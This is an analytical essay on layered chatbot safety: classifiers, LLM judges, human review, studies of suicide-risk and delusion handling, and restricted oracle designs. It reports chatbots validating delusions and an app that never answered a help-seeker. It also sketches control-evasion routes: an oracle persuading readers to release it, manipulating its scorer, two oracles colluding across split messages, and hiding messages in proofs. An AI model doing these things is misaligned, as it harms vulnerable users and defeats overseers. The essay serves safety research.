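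The next filter is a classifier on the user's message, a separate program that estimates how likely the message is to belong to a category such as suicidal intent. It can act before the chatbot writes anything. In September 2025 OpenAI was beginning to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). A classifier that sees one message at a time misses anything that depends on earlier messages. For example, it would treat "What time does he get home?" as harmless even if the user had written the day before about wanting to hurt him.

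Another classifier checks the chatbot's reply before the user sees it. This filter doesn't depend on how the request was worded, so it can catch harmful text that a clever prompt has drawn out of the model. OpenAI blocks replies that its classifiers identify as breaking the rules, with stronger protections for minors and people who haven't logged in. It acknowledged in 2025 that some content had got through, usually because the classifier had rated it as less serious than it was. An output classifier also can't easily detect what a reply leaves out. For example, if a user says they can't go on and the chatbot responds with a cheerful soup recipe, the reply contains nothing to block.

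A judge is a language model that receives the whole conversation and answers questions about it, such as whether the chatbot encouraged a false belief. It can detect patterns that no single message shows, but it costs more to run, so a developer may use it only on a sample of conversations or on those another filter has flagged. The user may already have acted on the replies by the time the judge reads them.

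Human reviewers come last and see only what the earlier filters pass to them. In August 2025 OpenAI had a small team review conversations in which users planned to harm others. The team could ban accounts and, if the threat was imminent, contact the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

### Sensitivity, specificity and precision

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a filter flags. Specificity is the share of everything else that it correctly leaves alone. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are what the filter looks for. A developer can measure sensitivity and specificity on a test set, but precision also depends on *p*, the share of all items that are real cases:

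precision = (p × sensitivity) ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)].

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. A filter with 90% sensitivity finds 1,350 of those 1,500. If its specificity is 99%, it also wrongly flags 9,985 of the other 998,500 users, so its precision is 1,350 ÷ 11,335, or 12%. Raising the specificity to 99.9% cuts the false alarms to about 1,000 and raises the precision to 57%.

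Rarer problems make this worse. All the figures below assume 90% sensitivity:

| What the filter looks for | How common it is | Precision at 99% specificity | Precision at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | 12% | 57% |
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 6% | 39% |
| Messages with any sign of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% of messages | 4% | 31% |
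| Users who want to cause mass deaths (invented figure) | 1 in 10 million | 0.0009% | 0.009% |

The first three rates are OpenAI's estimates. In the last row, a filter with 99.9% specificity applied to 900 million users would flag 81 of the 90 dangerous people, along with about 900,000 harmless ones.

The same arithmetic makes OpenAI's estimates uncertain. A detector with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about 0.1% of users, which is two thirds of the 0.15% that OpenAI reported. The company warns that small differences in measurement can change such numbers significantly, and it did not publish its detector's sensitivity or specificity.

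False alarms also accumulate. If a filter checks each user once a week with 99.9% specificity, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 5% of ordinary users at least once in a year. At 99% specificity, it will wrongly flag 41%. People could not easily review all the flags. With 900 million weekly users, the 99.9% filter would raise about 2.1 million flags a week. At five minutes each, checking them would take roughly 4,400 full-time reviewers.

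### The cost of each error

A precision of 12% means about seven false alarms for each person found. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens after the flag. If the chatbot only asks how the user is feeling, a false alarm takes a few seconds of the user's time, and reaching one person in distress is easily worth seven unnecessary questions. If police are sent to the person's home, about seven households get a frightening visit for every one that might have needed it.

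A response is generally worthwhile when the benefit of reaching one real case exceeds the harm of one false alarm multiplied by (1 − precision) ÷ precision. If the response doesn't help the person, the benefit is zero, however accurate the filter is.

Refusing is easy for the developer but can harm the user. A strict filter turns away nurses, novelists and bereaved relatives, as well as people in distress who have finally decided to tell someone. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* compares an abrupt refusal to a therapist who walks out when the conversation becomes difficult. It cites research linking premature endings in psychotherapy to poorer outcomes, and evidence that people often improve during supported contact with a crisis line. This evidence is indirect, since nobody in those studies was talking to a chatbot, but it is a good reason to test refusals before assuming they are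 safe.

### The same models through apps and APIs

The March 2026 tests by Cantor and colleagues, who put the same questions about suicide to five chatbots through consumer apps and through APIs, show both kinds of error. The API calls used no system prompt, meaning no standing instructions to the model, and none of the app's outer filters. The table gives the share of replies that directly answered the question:

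| Model | Six very-high-risk questions, API | Same questions, app | Request for advice from someone with suicidal thoughts, API | Same request, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 0.2% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.6) | 48.2% | 0% | 98% | 100% |
| Gemini (3 Flash) | 15.8% | 14.3% | 97% | 91% |
| Grok (4.1 Fast) | 43.0% | 2.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama (4 Scout) | 16.7% | 0.2% | 100% | 90% |

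Clinicians would usually want an app to directly answer someone asking for help, but a direct answer to a very-high-risk question is usually a failure. Claude's app did well on both. Grok's app blocked nearly all the dangerous answers, but in 100 attempts it never directly answered the person who asked for advice. Some of those replies may still have named a crisis service, because Cantor and colleagues counted a reply that only redirected the person as an indirect answer.

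At the next level of risk, the models also answered directly much more often through APIs (80.1%) than in apps (48.4%). The apps' additional filters and instructions probably explain most of this gap, but outsiders cannot tell which ones matter. Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts for their apps, while Meta and OpenAI do not. Other companies' products, which usually add their own instructions, probably fall between the two figures. Apps aren't always stricter, since ChatGPT gave 35 direct answers to the most dangerous questions in its app and only one through its API.

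Longer conversations also differ between app and API. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns in which a language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the app. GPT-5 was somewhat worse in the app. When they retested one API model two months later under the same name, its behaviour had completely reversed. The human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 for overall behaviour), so small differences between systems mean little. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) also found that app and API results differ on benchmarks in general. Safety test results may therefore not hold for another model, another interface or a later date.

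### Checking automated judges against clinicians

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared automated judges with clinicians on VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. Language models played users with different levels of risk in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. Three clinicians from a pool of six rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and kept to the limits of an AI. Four language models then rated the same conversations with the same rubric.

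The clinicians' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.77. The main judge, GPT-4o, scored 0.81 against the clinicians' majority verdict. The higher score doesn't show that the judge is more reliable than a clinician, because a majority verdict contains less individual error than one person's rating. When Bentley and colleagues counted GPT-4o as another rater alongside the clinicians, overall agreement was 0.76, almost the same as without it.

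The judges were less good at catching the worst replies, which a filter needs to do. They identified between 77% and 85% of the 106 ratings that most clinicians had put in the category "high potential for harm". GPT-4o also used that category in 53 of the 868 cases where an individual clinician had chosen a milder one, a false-alarm rate of about 6%. Some of these cases have no agreed answer, and when two clinicians disagreed, the most common split was between best practice and high potential for harm.

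According to the clinicians' ratings, the chatbots almost always noticed the risk. But in 53% of the ratings on asking about it, the clinician judged the chatbot potentially harmful because it had not checked whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe at that moment.

Judges, too, seem to miss omissions more often than explicit statements. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) tested a judge called ASTRA on 100 clinician-written conversations between users and an AI therapist. ASTRA flagged all 21 conversations in which the user showed signs of self-harm, with no false alarms. It caught only 17 of the 23 in which the therapist encouraged self-harm or failed to respond properly.

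ASTRA's perfect score came from a test with only 79 conversations that lacked signs of self-harm, so its true specificity could be as low as 95%. At that specificity, if 0.15% of users showed such signs, about 97% of its alarms would be false. Showing with confidence that a filter has 99.9% specificity would take about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

Using several judges helps less than one might hope. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes, the majority will be right 97% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 90% of the time. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges with two human raters on 64 replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. The judges' agreement with the humans ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, and a majority vote scored 0.74. The two weaker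 judges or shared mistakes could explain why the vote did no better than the best judge.

A judge is likely to share the mistakes of a system it resembles. Companies train many models on similar text and reward them for similar things, so a model that writes a flattering reply may also rate that reply as acceptable. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o's agreement with clinicians was highest (0.92) for conversations with GPT-4o itself, which is some evidence against a large bias of this kind. But the other judges' agreement with clinicians on those conversations was not clearly different, so the conversations may have been easier to rate.

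Developers' own results depend on the same kind of grading. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 gave compliant replies in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%, according to its automated evaluation. Clinicians who reviewed replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time. If about half the replies were acceptable, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the clinicians' agreement was roughly 0.4 to 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The improvement is probably real, but some of the clinicians would presumably reject some of the replies counted as compliant.

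### Acceptable messages that add up to harm

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his colleagues have gone quiet around him, and the chatbot says that must feel lonely. He wonders whether they are reading his email, and it says his suspicion is understandable. A week later he has a list of coincidences, and it helps him arrange them by date. The chatbot never asks whether he is sleeping. A reviewer could defend each reply, but together they have helped him build a case against his colleagues.

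A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own earlier agreement with the user. By the fortieth message, disagreeing would mean contradicting much of what it has written. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) found that failures followed this accumulated acceptance of the user's premises, and that sympathy for the user's feelings did not have the same effect.

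They compared pairs of simulated 16-turn conversations. In both, the user grew more distressed and finally spoke of harming themselves or others, but in one the distress was part of a delusion, such as a belief that the AI was a god. The six models recognised distress about equally often in both versions, but directed the user to help up to 4.5 times less often in the delusional one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 53% and 61% for three smaller open models.

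Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real conversations. They took 589 extracts, averaging about 19 messages, from the logs of 18 of the 19 users in the earlier chat-log study. At each point where the user had written something, they gave a newer model the exact conversation up to then and had a judge score its next reply. Results for some of the 18 model configurations were:

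| Model | Endorsed the delusion | Discouraged self-harm | Facilitated self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot replies | 85.4% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 30.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% | 7.0% |

Each column uses extracts that the researchers chose because the original chatbot had shown that behaviour. This selection exaggerates the improvement over the original replies. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, yet it appears to improve by almost 50 points on endorsing delusions when tested again. It is fairer to compare the newer models with GPT-4o's second attempt, and GPT-5.4 still does far better.

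A longer conversation history made GPT-5.4 behave worse. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, it failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the short extracts and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added. The second figure excludes conversations without that much history, so the two don't cover exactly the same cases. But in a separate analysis that controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved in a given way, each additional 100 messages still increased delusional behaviour and reduced discouragement of harm by about 4 percentage points each.

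In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, but the chart it published covers users who asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. GPT-5.4 also didn't facilitate self-harm in any of the DelusionEval extracts. The best models now rarely help with self-harm, but they still often fail to discourage it.

When a model recognizes a problem also matters. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each simulated day, from a stressed and isolated user who gradually developed psychosis. Three Claude 4.5 models began to treat the problem as a possible mental health condition between days 3 and 6. GPT-5.1 took until day 7 or day 14, depending on the version. Six other models took until at least day 21, and four never did.

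Models that recognised the problem did not always change their advice. Neither version of GPT-5.1 ever suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot, although the user's delusion involved AI. The Claude 4.5 models suggested it on 23 to 28 of the 30 days. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the first of them to do so, which Sterna and colleagues consider premature. A lonely person with mild symptoms might well feel dismissed by such an early suggestion. The experiment cannot show which approach is better for the user, because the 30 messages were fixed in advance, so a good reply on day 5 could not change what the user wrote on day 6.

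### Scoring a whole conversation

A developer could build a conversation-level score from the message-level classifiers it already has. If a classifier gives each message a risk between 0 and 1, one simple rule is

new score = 0.9 × old score + risk of the latest message,

with an alarm when the score reaches 1. A message with the maximum risk sets off the alarm immediately. A message with a risk of 0.2 does not, but seven in a row bring the score to 1.04. If the conversation turns to harmless things, the score falls by 10% with each message and halves in about seven. For a user who returns every evening, it would make more sense for the score to fall with time than with the number of messages.

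The user's messages and the chatbot's replies need separate scores, because a rise in each calls for a different response. If the user's score is rising, the chatbot may need to ask about safety. If the chatbot's own score is rising, because it has been agreeing with everything or claiming to be conscious, the developer needs to change the chatbot. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* suggests tracking signals such as how certain the user sounds, whether contradictions get resolved when someone raises them, and whether the chatbot recalls an old message, validates it and then escalates.

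The alarm should go off before a crisis, and it need not lead straight to a refusal. Mild responses can start at a low score, even though most alarms there will be false. For instance, the chatbot could stop praising the user's ideas, or a more careful model could take over. At a higher score, the chatbot could ask directly about safety and help the user think of someone to contact. Human review should require the highest score because it is the most expensive response and intrudes most on privacy.

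Early evidence suggests that such a score can help. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that users' delusional language grew substantially less when a chatbot based its replies on a running measure of that language. Aquilina and colleagues tested several versions of the idea by having each model assess the user before replying. Assessing distress made replies safer in ordinary conversations, but not when the user was delusional. Assessing delusion and adding guidance on how to respond significantly reduced the number of replies that confirmed the delusion, but the models still offered help less often than they did in conversations without delusions. The weakest models were also unreliable at recognising delusions, so scoring would probably work better with a separate, stronger model.

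Moving the user to a model that reasons for longer may not be enough by itself. In DelusionEval, setting GPT-5.4 to reason more made no statistically significant difference to delusional behaviour. Qwen3.5, an open model, often used its reasoning to justify a harmful reply as role-play or creative writing.

Some warning signs appear only across separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI says that in difficult tests spanning several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, and a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 10%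 to 15%. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for accuracy, so a few users may get more cautious replies because of something they never said.

### What filters cannot reach

Every filter in the pipeline depends on what people write. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* reports that psychiatrists find the patients at highest risk are sometimes the ones who say least, and that people with very strange ideas may be no danger to anyone. A filter could therefore detect every sign of suicidal intent in text and still miss many of the people in danger. It would also miss someone who loses sleep and stops seeing friends because of conversations that look harmless. The paper proposes asking users afterwards how certain they feel and how strongly they want to continue, and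 following up on their sleep and behaviour, which transcripts don't record.

Serious failures are also too rare to provide many test cases. DelusionEval had only 21 extracts, from five people, in which the original chatbot facilitated self-harm. Developers can simulate more users, but clinicians in the VERA-MH study rated the realism of the simulated users' communication at only 2.9 out of 5 on average. The researchers told the simulated users how openly to disclose their thoughts, but the clinicians' impressions matched those instructions only 36.5% of the time. People who barely hint at what they are feeling are probably the hardest for a filter to detect, and they also seem hard to simulate. Fixed test sets also become less useful once developers train models on them.

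Human reviewers are additional readers whom a persuasive system's text can mislead, much like the gatekeeper in an AI-box experiment, and they may have the power to ban an account or call the police. They may also become careless if nearly every case they see is a false alarm. The work can be distressing too, and Bentley and colleagues made mental health support available to their raters even though all the conversations were simulated.

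Finally, most of the pipeline is part of the developer's service and does not come with the model. A company that builds a game or a homework helper on an API has to add its own crisis filters, and it may have no clinical expertise. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without a classifier, judge or reviewer, which leaves only the model's training. In the tests by Aquilina and colleagues, the four models that most often confirmed delusions were all open models.

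## Restricting what the system can say

A developer who cannot trust any filter to catch harmful text can instead limit what the system is able to write, or change how it is rewarded for what it writes. Armstrong and O'Rorke designed the counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles for a deliberately pessimistic case, in which an ordinary oracle could give at least one answer that would lead people to release it.

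### A forecast that makes itself true

A toy model in Armstrong and O'Rorke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) shows how a forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose a company would earn a profit of 6 if nobody read a forecast. If investors and customers do read one, it earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of whatever the forecast says:

profit = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × forecast = 4.2 + 0.6 × forecast.

A forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8, so the forecast is too low. Correcting it to 7.8 raises the profit again, to 8.88. The corrections get smaller, and the forecast settles at 10.5, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. If people read a system's forecasts and the system is rewarded for accuracy, its best forecast is 10.5. That forecast would raise the company's profit by 75%, although nobody asked the system to change anything.

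A prediction's influence may be welcome when it raises profit, but a forecast of a fuel shortage can cause the shortage by sending drivers out to fill their tanks. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 survey of the field, treats this kind of influence as common to all predictions about people, though it must often be tiny.

Some forecasting questions have several self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. An answer of 10% would come true because she would lose funding, and 90% would come true because everyone would work harder. An answer of 80% would also come true, but only precariously. The oracle's answer therefore helps determine what happens to the company.

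Rewarding accuracy doesn't lead an oracle to choose sensibly between the two forecasts. If the penalty is the squared error, the expected penalty for a correct probability *p* is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both 10% and 90%, so the oracle would score equally well by sinking the startup or saving it. If the lower forecast were 5% instead of 10%, its expected penalty would be about 0.05, and the oracle would score best by predicting failure. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) notes more generally that such scores reward a system for pushing outcomes towards extremes. This could happen even if nobody trained the system on the effects of its forecasts, for example if it searches possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score.

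### The counterfactual oracle

The counterfactual oracle breaks the link between influence and reward. It works like this:

1. People ask about something a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit in three months.
2. The oracle writes an answer, and chance determines whether anyone will see it.
3. Usually, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
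4. Occasionally, an erasure event hides the answer from everyone. An automated system waits for the real result, compares it with the answer, and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is therefore

R′ = I_E × R,

where *R* is the score for accuracy and I_E is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise.

*R* has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting what it really expects. One such rule sets the score to minus the squared error. If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, a forecast of 6 scores −4 in either case. A forecast of 8 scores 0 half the time and −16 the other half, an average of −8.

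The oracle gains nothing by influencing readers. Suppose that erasure events happen 1% of the time and that some answer would persuade readers to release the system. In the other 99% of cases, the oracle's reward is zero whatever the readers do. In the 1% where it is scored, nobody reads the answer, so the persuasive answer is just a bad forecast. The oracle therefore earns the most reward by predicting what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

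This reasoning fails if the oracle can manipulate the automated scorer. It also fails if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Some questions also need an experiment. Armstrong and O'Rorke point out that asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Training can be slow too, since the oracle learns only from erased answers. If it needed 1,000 erased answers and one answer in a hundred were erased, people would have to ask 100,000 questions.

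Armstrong and O'Rorke tried the design on 26 fictional companies, whose profits would range from 0 to 25 if no forecast were published. They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to predict each company's profit. The error fell to zero when nobody saw the forecasts. When the public did see them, profits followed the same formula as in the toy model, and a substantial error remained however long the network was trained.

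The formula gives the size of that error. A fully trained oracle forecasts the profit a company would earn if no one read the forecast, and the actual profit is then 1.3 times as high. For the company that would have earned 25, the forecast is 7.5 too low, and the average error across all 26 companies is 3.75. Users who know the formula can privately multiply each forecast by 1.3. But if they publish the corrected figure, the public will react to it and it will be wrong again.

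Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, since anyone reading it knows that somebody has read it. Heitzig would have the oracle report a range set by a fixed rule, so that it still has influence but can't choose what to report. In simple cases, the range runs from what would happen without an answer to the value that repeated corrections would reach, which is 6 to 10.5 for the toy company. The range can be too wide to help much. In the startup example, a version of the rule that includes every self-fulfilling answer gives 10% to 90%.

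The counterfactual oracle therefore suits questions where reading the answer changes little, such as next week's rainfall. It is least accurate for widely published forecasts about people, where an ordinary oracle would have the most influence.

### The low-bandwidth oracle

A low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a list that people have checked in advance. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". The oracle may still earn more reward by escaping, but no answer on the list would let it escape.

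The reward must depend on one answer at a time. In Armstrong and O'Rorke's example, the oracle is asked which of several stocks will do best over the next week. The reward runs from 1 for naming the best stock to 0 for naming the worst, and the episode then ends. If the oracle were rewarded for its results over many questions, it could gain by giving a series of individually harmless answers that are dangerous in combination.

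Using two oracles can also undermine a limit on message length. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, because there are only 2⁵ = 32 and each can be checked. Someone who needs a 10-bit answer might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. Together, the two can produce 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, which nobody has checked. If people can't tell whether the first half is right until they have the second, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message, because both would gain if it worked. The solution is to verify the first half, reward that oracle and shut it down before starting the next. This is possible only if the question splits into parts whose answers can be checked separately.

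A user can also get around the limit on purpose. Somebody who wants a forbidden document can ask whether its first bit is 1, then its second, and so on. A page of 2,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 16,000 questions. A program could easily ask that many, so the operators need to limit the number of questions as well as the answers.

Another reason to control the questions is that checking a list of answers means little unless the checkers know what people will ask. "Yes" is a harmless answer to "Is Paris in France?" but possibly a fatal one to "Can I take these two medicines together?"

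Unlike a counterfactual oracle, a low-bandwidth oracle is rewarded when people read its answer, so it can still gain reward by making self-fulfilling forecasts. If it names a stock and investors rush to buy, the stock may do best for that reason alone. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely option makes it likely.

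### Output that a machine can check

Readers don't have to trust an answer if a machine can check it for them, and mathematics is the clearest case. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, generally by computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) proposed mathematical software as a limited kind of oracle that researchers could study rigorously.

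In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one program checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

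The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. The communities had confirmed that the formal statement is correct, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. The system that wrote the proof could not have affected the checking programs by being persuasive.

The checkers could not confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Experts in Lean and number theory had to vet it, because a valid proof may be a proof of something else. In November 2026 theHigherGeometer quoted the finding in Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that, of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did. In one case, the paper claims a proof of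 a conjecture open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is one of the paper's corollaries. The post recommends extra tests whenever an AI has written the code.

Proof checkers can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that AI models became very good at finding these bugs in 2026, and that some people worried a model might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen a model try this without being told to. The best defence is a checker that has been proved to reject every invalid proof. Two such checkers accepted the Riemann proof, as did several others written independently in different programming languages.

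Finally, checking a proof does not show what readers will do after reading it. A correct proof that some encryption method is weak could help a thief. Any theorem also has many valid proofs, and a system could in principle hide a message in its choice of proof, or in the names and comments in its code. The operators could prevent this by sending the proof straight to the checker and telling people only whether it passed. That would reduce the output to one bit but also withhold the new ideas that mathematicians most want to read.

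### Imitation does not need a motive

News coverage of suicides provides the most reliable evidence that text leads to harm, so it is a good test case for all three restrictions. Anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

News stories can lead readers to imitate a death even though editors don't want this, so removing a system's motive to influence readers doesn't remove the risk. If people asked a counterfactual oracle to predict tomorrow's front page, it would get the most reward by reproducing such a story exactly, including any details that safe-messaging guidelines tell journalists to leave out. Its readers would then see the same text as the newspaper's readers.

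A short list works better because a developer can check each of the 32 replies against the guidelines and remove anything that describes a method or romanticises a death. But someone in distress gets a stock reply when they may need one that responds to what they wrote.

Even a very short message can prompt imitation. Suppose parents ask an oracle whether most families at their school are keeping their children home tomorrow, and it truthfully answers "yes". The answer is a single bit, but some parents will keep their own children home because others are doing so. Limiting a message's length limits how much it can explain or argue, but a one-bit message can still reach a million readers and influence what many of them do.

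Formal proofs pass the test easily because a theorem contains no person to imitate, but they cover very few of the questions people ask. For example, nobody can yet write "Should I see a doctor about this?" as a formal statement that a machine could check.

### Whether restricted systems can compete

The usual objection to these designs is that people will choose something more useful. A system that writes sentences is more helpful than one that only answers "yes" or "no", one that holds a conversation is more helpful still, and one that can also send emails saves its user work. Developers who keep their systems more restricted lose customers to those who don't. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pressure in training, which rewards models for satisfying users' requests. It adds that deliberately limiting a model's answers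 could seem like a way of manipulating its users.

One reply is that a restriction can make a system more useful. Without a checker, few people would have had reason to trust 17 million lines of AI-written proof. A hospital might prefer a system that picks from 30 approved warnings to one that writes its own. This reply works where mistakes have serious consequences and buyers can tell a reliable answer from an unreliable one. It is much weaker for companionship and everyday advice, where users come for open-ended conversation.

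Another reply is that developers need to restrict only the systems they trust least, or only the questions where a bad answer would do the most damage. Most of the product then stays the same, so competition is less of a problem. A rule that binds every developer would do more to solve the remaining problem than restraint by a single company. Mattsson and colleagues think that developers might accept such a "safety tax" in favourable economic and political circumstances.

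### Predictors without goals

Some researchers hope to avoid the trade-off by building a system that is highly capable but has no goals. The best-developed proposal is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its central component is a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to train the Predictor. The training data separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. The Predictor learns from a fixed set of data and gets no reward from any answer it gives to users, so training never rewards it for the effects of its published answers. A counterfactual oracle achieves something similar by hiding some answers.

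Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

*R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that fit the data about equally well, before training favours any of them. *C* is how much training could multiply that share by accident. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors that nothing in the training rewards. They have not measured either, so the theorem shows what would have to be true for the design to be safe.

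In Scientist AI, the Predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each possible answer, and separate code chooses between self-fulfilling answers using written rules that people can audit. Heitzig proposes the range described above as one such rule.

The same code includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too far. It is the only one of these designs that directly accounts for the effect on readers, so it could in principle catch an honest text that leads to imitation. The threshold would need to be strict. For a rare harm, the 13% rise after news of celebrity suicides is an increase of about 0.12 in the log-odds, the scale the guardrail uses. A guardrail that withheld only answers that doubled the odds (an increase of 0.69) would not withhold that news. The Predictor would also have to predict accurately how people respond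 to a text, which the available studies leave very uncertain for chatbots.

The theorem doesn't cover this kind of harm. Bengio and colleagues limit it to dangers that come from the Predictor's own hidden goals, and exclude misuse, honest mistakes and the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor. The design is also unfinished, since they describe what sorting the training data must achieve but not a complete way to do it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, said there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which may be true for hidden goals but probably isn't for misuse.

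LawZero plans to use Scientist AI mainly to supervise other systems. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes a software patch, and the Predictor's estimates of the consequences determine whether the patch can go ahead. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI screening the prompts sent to a more powerful agent could not reliably block every harmful one. It also asks why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the Scientist AI were equally capable. One answer is that the agent can act, unlike the Predictor, but letting it act brings back the dangers that a text-only system was supposed to avoid.

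### A limit on public advice

Mattsson and colleagues proved a limit that applies to an oracle with no goals of its own. They model a zero-sum conflict between a defender and an attacker, in which an AI gives advice but can't tell which of the two is asking. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, refused to help plan how to make a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to be the likely victim and asked what to watch for, it listed tactics that a bully could use just as well.

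According to the theorem, if such an AI always gives the defender enough information to find their best strategy, it can never keep the attacker from finding theirs. The attacker can ask the AI the same question as the defender, and in almost all games of this kind, anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can easily work out the attacker's.

An AI that says less can still help the defender. In one of the paper's examples, the world is in one of four equally likely states, and the defender and its opponent receive the same information. If the AI always reveals the state, the defender wins half the time, the same as with no advice. If the AI reveals only the two states where this helps the defender, and says nothing otherwise, the defender wins three quarters of the time.

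The theorem rules out perfect help without harm, but it doesn't show how much harm a slightly less helpful answer would prevent. It also doesn't apply if the AI can learn who is asking, which is one reason developers limit some models to approved users.
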